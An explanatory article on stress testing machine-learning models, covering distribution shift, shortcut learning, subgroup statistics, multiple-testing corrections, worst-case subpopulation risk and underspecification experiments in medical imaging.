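# Stress testing machine-learning models: how failures across groups, conditions and scenarios are found and reported

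## What a stress test of a model is

Stress testing a machine-learning model means evaluating it on inputs chosen to check a particular required behaviour. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. A model trained on enough photographs of skin lesions, each labelled with a diagnosis, can sort new photographs into benign and malignant. Developers usually judge such a model by its average score on photographs not used in training. A stress test checks something narrower, such as whether the model is as accurate on dark skin as on light skin, or whether it still works on pictures from a cheaper camera. These checks matter because a model with a good average score can fail badly for certain people, in certain places or under certain conditions.

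The term "stress test" is older than machine learning. Hardware engineers heat, cool and shake devices to find the weak ones. IEEE's *Stress Test* describes burn-in testing, in which they run semiconductors at raised voltage and temperature for tens to hundreds of hours. Software engineers load a system beyond its specified limits or give it less memory than it should have, according to the ISO definition in imbus' glossary entry *stress testing*. In banking, the Federal Reserve (2026) estimates the losses, revenues and remaining capital of large US banks in a hypothetical recession. That year's exercise includes 32 banks, according to a background document (Federal Reserve, 2026). The machine-learning sense is closest to the banking one, because the stress comes from what the inputs contain rather than how many arrive, and the tester has to describe an adverse situation before finding out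 what happens in it.

### The held-out test

Developers usually evaluate a model with a held-out test. They collect labelled examples, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest, and score it on the examples they set aside. Because the split is random, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they are called in-distribution.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a score on a held-out test set supports a claim about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. The claim is only about an average, and the score no longer supports it when the data come from a different distribution. Even within those limits, the score is an estimate with sampling error. It can also become less reliable over time, because developers tend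 to reuse one test set over many rounds of work. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that information then leaks from the test set into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

A small invented example shows how much an average can leave out. Suppose 90% of cases are common and 10% are rare, and two models have these accuracies:

| | Common cases | Rare cases | Average | Errors in 1,000 cases |
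|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 27 common, 40 rare |
| Model B | 93% | 96% | 93.3% | 63 common, 4 rare |

Each model makes 67 errors, so a held-out test gives no reason to prefer either. The choice still matters a great deal for a person whose case is rare, because Model A is wrong ten times as often as Model B on rare cases. The tie also depends on the share of cases that are rare. If that share is *r*, Model A scores 97 − 37*r* and Model B scores 93 + 3*r*, which are equal only when *r* = 0.1. In a clinic where 30% of cases are rare, A falls to 85.9% and B rises to 93.9%. In a clinic with no rare cases, A is better by four points.

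A slice is a subset of the data that shares some property, like the rare cases here. The tester may name it in advance, or an algorithm may find it. A subgroup is a slice of people who share a characteristic, such as women over 60.

Averages have another problem that reporting by slice does not fix. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that the usual score gives every error the same weight. Mistaking a person for an animal lowers a vision system's score as much as mistaking a cat for a dog. The score also ignores surroundings, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is about to cross. Model B's four errors on rare cases could in principle do more harm than Model A's forty, and no accuracy figure, however finely broken down, would show whether they do.

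### Ways in which the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Data from the later, different source are called out-of-distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the standard categories of shift according to which part of the relation between an input *x* and its correct label *y* changes.

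In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, p(*y*|*x*), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, the frequency of the labels, p(*y*), changes, but cases with a given label look the same as before. This happens when a disease is more common in one region than another, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, call it prevalence shift. In concept shift, p(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. Castro and colleagues suggest this could happen in medicine when two health centres use slightly different grading scales and give the same scan different grades.

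Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying shift, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or continents, written P = Σ *q*<sub>d</sub>P<sub>d</sub>. Under subpopulation shift, each domain's distribution P<sub>d</sub> stays the same and only the weights *q*<sub>d</sub> change. The invented clinics above are the smallest possible case. In a real example from *WILDS*, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, so its average accuracy depends heavily on the share of images from Africa. *WILDS* distinguishes subpopulation shift from the case in which new data come from domains absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no patients.

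The categories are useful because they call for different responses. Label shift can sometimes be handled with arithmetic. A model might flag 90% of sick patients and clear 90% of healthy ones. If 100 patients in 1,000 are sick, it flags 90 of them along with 90 healthy people, so half of its alarms are correct. If only 10 in 1,000 are sick, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so one alarm in twelve is correct. Accuracy is 90% in both cases. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate this without collecting new scans. Castro and colleagues see no such solution for concept shift, short of recalibrating the labels or redoing part of the labelling. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction meant for label shift may make a model's probabilities much less reliable when the actual cause is covariate shift.

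In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner. A hospital then uses the model on patients with a different range of ages, scanned with weaker clinical scanners. The images differ in quality, the brains differ in size and appearance, and some tumour types are more or less common than in the training data.

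### Shortcuts

A shift is most damaging when the model relies on a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One image classifier recognised cows well as long as they stood on grass. A pneumonia detector did reasonably well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and could make a decent guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions.

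No held-out test would have exposed these, and a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data perfectly: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A random split puts the same regularities into the training and test sets, so all three rules pass the test. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

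But the test has to break the regularity the model relies on, so a tester needs some idea of what the shortcut might be. Varying the size of the shapes, for example, would have ruled out pixel counting but not the position rule. Two models from the same training procedure may also rely on different shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed and got models that scored the same on held-out tests but behaved differently elsewhere, a problem they call underspecification.

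### Three types of stress test

The term "stress test" is still used loosely. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) defines the goal as evaluating reliability by "identifying, modelling and simulating challenging scenarios", which would cover almost any hard input. D'Amour and colleagues define a stress test more strictly, as an evaluation that could show that a model violates a contract, meaning an explicit statement of how the model should behave. Under this definition, testing a model on a hard input counts as a stress test only if somebody has first decided what the model should do with that input.

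They distinguish three types, and the ink marks can serve to illustrate each of them.

A **stratified** test splits an existing test set by some feature and compares the scores. Here, scoring the lesions with ink and the lesions without ink separately would have immediately shown the difference between Models A and B. The method needs no new pictures, but it does need a record of which pictures have the feature, and enough pictures with and without it.

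A **shifted** test measures average performance on data from a different distribution. The tester might collect new photographs from a clinic where nobody marks lesions, or transform the existing ones, such as by adding noise to all of them. New data are more convincing, but they must be labeled and may differ from the old data in several ways, which makes a drop in the score hard to explain.

In a **contrastive** test, the tester changes one thing in a single input and compares the two outputs. For example, erasing the ink from a photograph should not change the diagnosis. Such a test can reveal effects that don't show up in average accuracy. If erasing the ink makes five correct diagnoses wrong and five wrong ones correct, accuracy stays the same even though the ink affects the output. When the edit should not change the answer, the tester does not need to know the right answer. The test's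 main weakness is that the edit may change more than the tester intended.

Researchers can measure how well a transformation stands in for a real shift. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, note that stress tests in medical imaging mostly consist of simple edits, such as changes to brightness or contrast. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on real X-rays from another. They then checked which artificial test came closest to the real change in performance. Results from the best of five simple edits had a correlation of 0.30 with the real change, while results from images that a generative model had redrawn as though they came from the other scanner had a correlation of 0.93.

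The generative model had seen images from both scanners during training, so the method can't help with a scanner that nobody has images from. The method did less well on mammograms, where the correlation was 0.69 and it underestimated the size of the drop. Still, passing a brightness test shows that a model tolerates changes in brightness, which these results suggest is weak evidence of how it will perform on a new scanner.

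### The parts of a scenario

The requirement that "the model should be robust" is too vague to test. *System Quality Attributes*, a chapter from a software-architecture textbook, makes the same point about calling a system modifiable, since every system is modifiable with respect to some changes and not others. The textbook recommends writing each requirement as a scenario with six parts. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to machine-learning models. Its running example is a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden, some of whom borrow a device that occasionally loses one of its colour channels.

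| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | The condition that arrives | A picture with its red, green or blue channel missing |
| Source | Where it comes from | A device on loan from the garden |
| Environment | The circumstances at the time | Normal operation |
| Artifact | The thing under test | The flower-identification model |
| Response | What should happen | The model identifies the flower |
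| Response measure | How to tell whether it did | The same success rate as on full-colour pictures |

In a scenario for a model, the tester specifies the input conditions, the context, the required behaviour and the measure of success. The tester can then derive the test data from these almost mechanically. For example, Brower-Sinning and colleagues remove one channel at a time from the original test pictures to make three new test sets, and compare the results using a standard statistical test for a difference between two samples.

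The response measure, the criterion for passing, is the part of a scenario most likely to go wrong. In a small test, finding no significant difference between rates does not establish that they are equal. One scenario has a firmer criterion of at least 90% accuracy on the flowers in each section of a garden, which amounts to a stratified test with a pass mark. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) includes sample requirements with and without a numerical threshold. One calls for detecting any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Another calls for identifying a person whatever their pose but sets no threshold, so a tester would have to supply one, along with a list of poses, before a model could fail it.

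To choose the conditions, the same guidance suggests considering variation among the people or things the model will deal with, outside influences such as weather or the limits of a sensor, and known ways the technology fails. The missing colour channel belongs to the last group.

### Stress tests and attacks

A stress tester chooses a condition in advance, such as a certain amount of blur, applies it to many inputs, and reports how often the model handles them correctly. A search for malicious attacks also feeds the model awkward inputs, but it looks for individual failures. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes adversarial examples as inputs that someone has deliberately altered to mislead a model but that still look ordinary. To find one, an attacker typically searches the possible small changes to an input for the most damaging one. A single success shows that a failure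 exists, but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

Stress tests and attacks often differ in the source of the stimulus. Mud on a road sign belongs in a stress test, while a sticker designed to make a car misread the sign is an attack. One reason *System Quality Attributes* gives for recording the source is that a system may need to treat a request from an untrusted source differently from the same request from a trusted one. The techniques overlap, because searches that find attacks can also look for ordinary, unaltered inputs on which a model fails.

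## What a finite number of tests can show

A stress test score comes from a limited number of inputs, and a second batch of the same size would give a slightly different score. The difference hardly matters on a test set of 50,000 images, but on a slice with only a few dozen cases it can be larger than the gap the tester is looking for.

### Accuracy in a small subgroup

Suppose a model is right about 90 of the 100 people in a subgroup. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model's true accuracy in the subgroup is *p*, one answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed accuracy and the true one:

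SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03

With enough cases, the observed accuracy roughly follows a normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 5.9 points, or about 84% to 96%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many patients. If the subgroup makes up 1% of patients, a tester would have to sample about 40,000 patients at random to find the 400 needed to reduce the margin to 3 points. The same problem arises in audits of named groups.

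Even this margin is a little too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations of language models with known true accuracy and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely for a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, because the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate value of *p* instead of from the observed accuracy. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 out of 100.

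The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large and the margin grows from 5.9 points to about 10. The same problem arises with several scans of one patient. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions still gave unreliable intervals on small datasets.

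The right width for an interval also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two language models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the population. A tester who writes 50 scenarios about wet roads usually wants to draw a conclusion about wet roads in general, which requires the wider interval.

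### Telling two groups apart

In the invented example of Models A and B, 100 rare cases were enough because chance would be very unlikely to produce scores as far apart as 60% and 96%. Most gaps of interest are smaller. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for one group and 90% accurate for another, and the tester has *n* people from each. The variances of the two scores add, so the observed gap has a standard error of √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)/*n*) = √(0.1375/*n*).

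At the usual 5% significance level, the tester reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, so the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The chance of detecting a gap that exists is called the test's power. For a five-point gap, setting 0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.1375/*n*) gives *n* ≈ 430 people per group. With 100 people per group, the power is only about 27%, so a tester would miss the gap nearly three times in four.

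A model's detection rate for a disease is measured only on people who have it, and they may be a small part of the group tested. If 2% of patients have the disease, a subgroup of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and a detection rate of 90% among those 20 has a margin of error of 13 percentage points. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested ways of training clinical models to do better for the worst-served patients, and none consistently beat ordinary training. But because groups were small and events were few, its estimates were imprecise and it may have lacked the power to detect real differences.

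Comparing two models takes fewer cases because both can answer the same questions. The tester measures the difference between their results on each question, and questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap.

### When no test fails

Sometimes a model passes every test. If each independent test fails with probability *p*, then *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this down to 5%, since any higher rate would have made a clean record less likely than that. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for early trials of medical treatments, gives the exact solution:

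(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. This approximation, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three, is good when *n* is above about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies within subgroups, such as one sex or age band.

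| Independent tests | Margin when 90% pass | Upper bound on the failure rate when all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 10.7 points | 9.5% |
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.6 points | 0.03% |

A tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, so developers of self-driving cars use simulation for rare accidents. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so after 30 tests without a failure the true rate could be 9% or zero.

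The tests must be independent draws from the conditions the claim is about. Running one picture 300 times through a model that always gives the same output for the same input counts as one test. Finding no failures also means little if nobody would have noticed one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded harms to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

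### Many slices at once

At a 5% significance level, a test flags a slice with no real problem one time in twenty. A tester who checks 200 such slices should expect about 10 false alarms. If the slices are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 28,000. If 10 of the 200 slices do have a problem and the test has 80% power, the tester should expect to find about 8 of them, along with 9.5 false alarms from the other 190, so more than half the alarms are false.

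The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 slices, each test uses a threshold of 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But to count as significant, an observed gap must then exceed 3.66 standard errors instead of 1.96. With 430 people per group, the power to detect the gap between 95% and 90% falls from 80% to about 20%, and restoring it to 80% requires about 1,100 people per group.

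The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It starts from a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real one. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and flags the first *k* slices. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, rather than the chance of having any. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that the guarantee holds in large samples if either the groups do not overlap or the outcome is yes or no.

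*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same procedure to flag subgroups, with p-values that do not assume any particular distribution of the data. In simulations in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a test of this family detected more real violations than the standard *t* test under the same correction, most clearly when the data were skewed. The same paper points out that if no group has a real problem, every flag is false, so limiting the share of false flags is then the same as limiting the chance of any flag.

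Another way to keep power is to test fewer slices. In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts prostate cancer, where an exhaustive search may turn up failing slices defined by eye colour or patient number. Testing each such slice uses up part of the allowance for false alarms. They prefer to choose a small number of slices based on what people know about the disease. When an algorithm searches for slices, the tester can run the search on one half of the data and the significance tests on the other.

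Neither remedy works well for combinations of attributes. Six attributes with four values each make 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 combinations. A test set of 10,000 people has on average 2.4 people in each, and collecting 100 in each would take at least 409,600 people. Yet the combinations can matter. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's error varied much more across groups defined by age and race together than across groups defined by either alone.

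### The worst share of the population

Li and colleagues avoid testing thousands of groups one by one. They estimate how badly the model does on the worst tenth, or any other chosen share, of the population, whoever is in it. The tester chooses a set of attributes *Z*, such as age, race and hospital, and a share α. Write μ(*Z*) for the average loss on inputs with attributes *Z*, where the loss might be the error rate. The worst-case loss *W*<sub>α</sub> is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole. It has a convenient formula:

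*W*<sub>α</sub> = min<sub>η</sub> { η + E[(μ(*Z*) − η)<sub>+</sub>]/α }

The subscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and the best η is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest. Financial analysts call this quantity conditional value at risk and use it to measure the average loss in a portfolio's worst outcomes.

A model might have an error rate of 2% on 80% of inputs, 10% on another 15%, and 40% on the remaining 5%. Its average error rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.1%. The worst tenth of inputs consists of the 5% with an error rate of 40% and an equal number from those at 10%, so its error rate is 25%. With η = 10%, the formula gives the same result, 10% + (0.05 × 30%)/0.10 = 25%. Any group in the data that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs, and that the chosen attributes can describe, therefore has an error rate of 25% or less, even if nobody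 has named it.

A tester who finds it hard to choose a share of inputs can instead set a limit on the loss and solve for the share. If the limit is 20%, the worst 15% of inputs just meets it. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness, and a smaller share is better.

The measured error rate of the worst tenth depends on which attributes are recorded. If the records do not distinguish the 5% group from the 15% group, the two merge into one with an error rate of 17.5%, and the worst tenth appears to have 17.5% error instead of 25%. If a tester instead treats every input as its own group, the worst tenth contains all the model's errors. These make up 5.1% of all inputs, so the worst tenth has an error rate of 51%. Any model with the same average error would have about the same rate, so this figure does not show which people the model fails.

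The tester also has to estimate μ(*Z*), because each case shows only whether the model was right that time. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, use it to pick out the worst share, and correct the result with losses observed in separate data. They prove that the corrected estimate can approach the true value at the usual 1/√*n* rate even when the second model learns more slowly. The error still grows as the share α shrinks, so small shares need more data.

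They applied this to 4,788 warfarin patients and four kinds of model. Simple linear regression did about as well as the more complicated models even on the worst 5% of patients, but for all four the loss there was up to six times the average. They also compared four satellite-image classifiers, all about 60% accurate on images up to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another had the lowest worst-case loss. The second was built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%, and in Africa it scored 38% against 31% to 33%. Choosing by worst-case loss would therefore have selected the better model without any of the later images. However, this is one comparison of four models, and earlier work had already suggested that CLIP would hold up well.

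### Letting only part of the data shift

The worst tenth of a hospital's patients may simply be its oldest patients. A tester who wants to know what happens when doctors change their habits needs the patients to stay the same. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester sort the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed (*F*), those that may shift (*S*), and the rest (*V*). The data distribution then factors as

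P(*V* | *S*, *F*) × P(*S* | *F*) × P(*F*)

and only the middle term changes. For laboratory tests, *F* could be a patient's age and health and *S* whether the doctor orders the test. The worst-case risk is again the average loss on the worst share α, with one added condition: the tester must take the same share α from every value of *F*, so that the mix of patients stays as it was.

In an invented example, half the patients are young and half are old, and a tenth of each group has had the test. The error rate for young patients is 2% without the test and 4% with it. For old patients, it is 10% without the test and 40% with it. The unrestricted worst tenth consists entirely of old patients, half of them tested, and has an error rate of (40 + 10)/2 = 25%. If the mix of ages has to stay fixed, the worst tenth consists of the tested patients from both groups, and its error rate is (4 + 40)/2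 = 22%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They evaluated it on 10,000 emergency patients from a hospital where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. Holding demographics and disease fixed, they found the 39% of the first hospital's patients on whom the model performed worst, and 23% of this group had also been given the test. The model's estimated accuracy on the group was roughly its actual accuracy at the second hospital. When they looked at smaller worst-performing groups, the link between having the test and having sepsis was weaker. They concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

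This is encouraging, but the check involved one pair of hospitals in the same network. Accuracy is also a crude measure here because only 2.1% of patients in the full dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time. Li and colleagues also argue that the estimator's proof contains an error and that the estimator does not fully correct for mistakes in the auxiliary models. Their objection applies to the estimates and confidence intervals, not to the definition of the risk.

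### How small a shift does the damage

A tester may have no idea how large a shift to expect. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem around. The tester states the loss *y* that would be unacceptable, and the method finds the smallest shift that produces it:

*I*<sub>*y*</sub> = min<sub>Q</sub> { *D*(Q‖P) : average loss under Q ≥ *y* }

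Here P is the current distribution, Q is a shifted one, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A larger *I*<sub>*y*</sub> means a more stable model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures easier to interpret than worst-case risk, because people can more readily say what loss is intolerable than how large a shift is plausible.

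The most damaging shift multiplies each case's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. In the example where the three groups have 2%, 10% and 40% error, suppose an average error of 10% is unacceptable. The smallest shift that produces it raises the hardest group from 5% of inputs to about 17.5% and cuts the easiest from 80% to about 66%, a divergence of 0.11. A model with 5.1% error in all three groups has the same average error before the shift, but no change in the groups' proportions could raise its average to 10%.

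Namkoong and colleagues motivate the measure with two models that predict who uses healthcare. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. They also prove that the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√*n* for a moderate *y* but can shrink more slowly for a large *y*, whichever estimator is used, because the result then depends on rare cases with very high loss, and any sample contains few of them.

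Changing the weights leaves each case as it was. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also allow the inputs themselves to change, as they would with a faulty measurement. Moving a case from *x̂* to *x* and giving it weight *w* instead of 1 costs

θ<sub>1</sub> *w* ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + θ<sub>2</sub> φ(*w*)

where φ is zero at *w* = 1, for instance φ(*w*) = *w* log *w* − *w* + 1. The stability score is the lowest average cost that brings the loss up to the tester's limit while the weights still average 1. An infinite θ<sub>1</sub> forbids changes to the inputs and leaves only shifts between subpopulations, and an infinite θ<sub>2</sub> does the reverse.

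On California income data, models trained on deliberately altered inputs were the most stable when the score emphasised altered inputs, while models trained with extra weight on hard cases did best when it emphasised changes in the population. Results were similar for health insurance and for deaths from COVID-19 in Brazil. This pattern is partly to be expected, because the training methods and the score use much the same kinds of change. Still, it shows that a stability score means little without the two θ values used to calculate it.

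A variant that allows only one input variable to change was more revealing. It showed that two income models were unusually sensitive to the variable that marks a person as American Indian. Blanchet and colleagues checked accuracy by race and found that one of the models, 82% accurate overall, was only 72% accurate for the worst-served group. Training against changes in that one variable improved accuracy for that group more than training against changes in all the racial variables.

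### What no method can infer without labels

All these calculations start from cases already collected and labelled. Reweighting can give rare cases more weight but cannot add cases missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events happen that never occur in an emergency department, so emergency data cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care. Blanchet and colleagues' method can move an input a short distance, but the tester has to choose how to measure that distance, and the label never changes. Reweighting also assumes that the loss for a given set of attributes stays the same, which may not be true under concept shift.

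In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that new data without labels are not, in general, enough to work out a model's new accuracy, even for someone who knows the old labelled distribution and the new inputs perfectly. Working it out also requires an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels.

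For example, half the patients at a hypothetical clinic are sick. A shadow appears on the scans of 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and the model diagnoses disease whenever it detects a shadow, which makes it 80% accurate. At a new clinic, 36% of scans have a shadow, compared with 60% at the first, and nobody has yet diagnosed the patients.

- If this is label shift, the disease has become rarer but looks the same. A shadow rate of 36% then implies that 10% of patients are sick, and accuracy falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.
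- If it is covariate shift, a scan with a shadow still means disease 75% of the time and a clear scan still means health 87.5% of the time. Accuracy rises to 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

The unlabelled scans are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could show whether the model has become better or worse.

Estimates from unlabelled data can still work well when the shift is of a suitable kind. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. It then uses the share of new cases above the threshold as the predicted accuracy on the new data. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also prove that the method must fail on some other shifts.

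The remaining option is to label some of the new data. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels are needed for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers instead of one. Suppose the set must contain the right answer at least 90% of the time for every class, such as each disease. A classifier could meet that standard by always returning every answer, but this would be useless. Without labels from the new setting, no rule can both meet the standard under every possible shift and keep the sets as small as they could be. Their method of setting a useful cut-off needs *m* labelled cases per class, where 0.9<sup>*m*</sup> ≤ δ/(2*K*), *K* is the number of classes and δ is the tolerated chance that any class falls short. This is the equation behind the rule of three, with an allowance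 for testing many classes at once. For δ = 5%, it requires 57 labelled cases per class with 10 classes and 79 with 100. These numbers are only enough to produce a cut-off. Making every cut-off accurate to within ε takes a number of labels per class proportional to (log *K*)/ε², so here too, halving the error takes four times the data.

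## Experiments that change the training run or the input

A tester who controls an experiment can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. In some of the best-known experiments of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines arbitrary details, such as the network's starting values. Developers usually pick a seed for convenience and don't think about it again.

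### Equally good models

A training procedure could return any model in a huge class, *F*. D'Amour and colleagues use *F*\* for the subset whose average loss on data from the training source is close to the lowest the procedure can reach. A held-out test cannot distinguish between these models. If they behave differently on other data, the procedure is underspecified, and the behaviour the developer gets depends on chance.

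The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person passes the disease on at rate β and stays infectious for *D* days. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early data can therefore determine this difference, but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.4 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting program started, and two forecasts that fitted the same data had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

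When a training procedure is underspecified, a model without a given flaw scores as well on the held-out test as a model with it. Retraining may remove the flaw or bring it back, and a developer who finds a way to choose the better model may lose no accuracy. The ink marks on skin lesions were a different problem. The ink carried information about the doctor's opinion, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the held-out test, and retraining would probably have produced the same flaw again.

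In each experiment, the researchers retrained a model several times, confirmed that the copies had nearly the same scores on held-out data, and measured how much their stress-test results differed. They also checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress-test score, and whether the differences were larger than sampling error would produce. Changing the seed produces models from only a small part of *F*\*, so the measured spread is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

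### Retinas and skin

In one medical experiment, researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They were trained on photographs from four types of camera and stress tested on photographs from a fifth. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten AUCs were further apart on the new camera than on the standard test set.

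Some of that is expected, because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. D'Amour and colleagues accounted for this difference but still found a spread that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.007). They also compared the calibration of two copies (how closely the stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease). The two were nearly identical on all four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth, so a clinic that bought the new camera would have got one or the other by chance.

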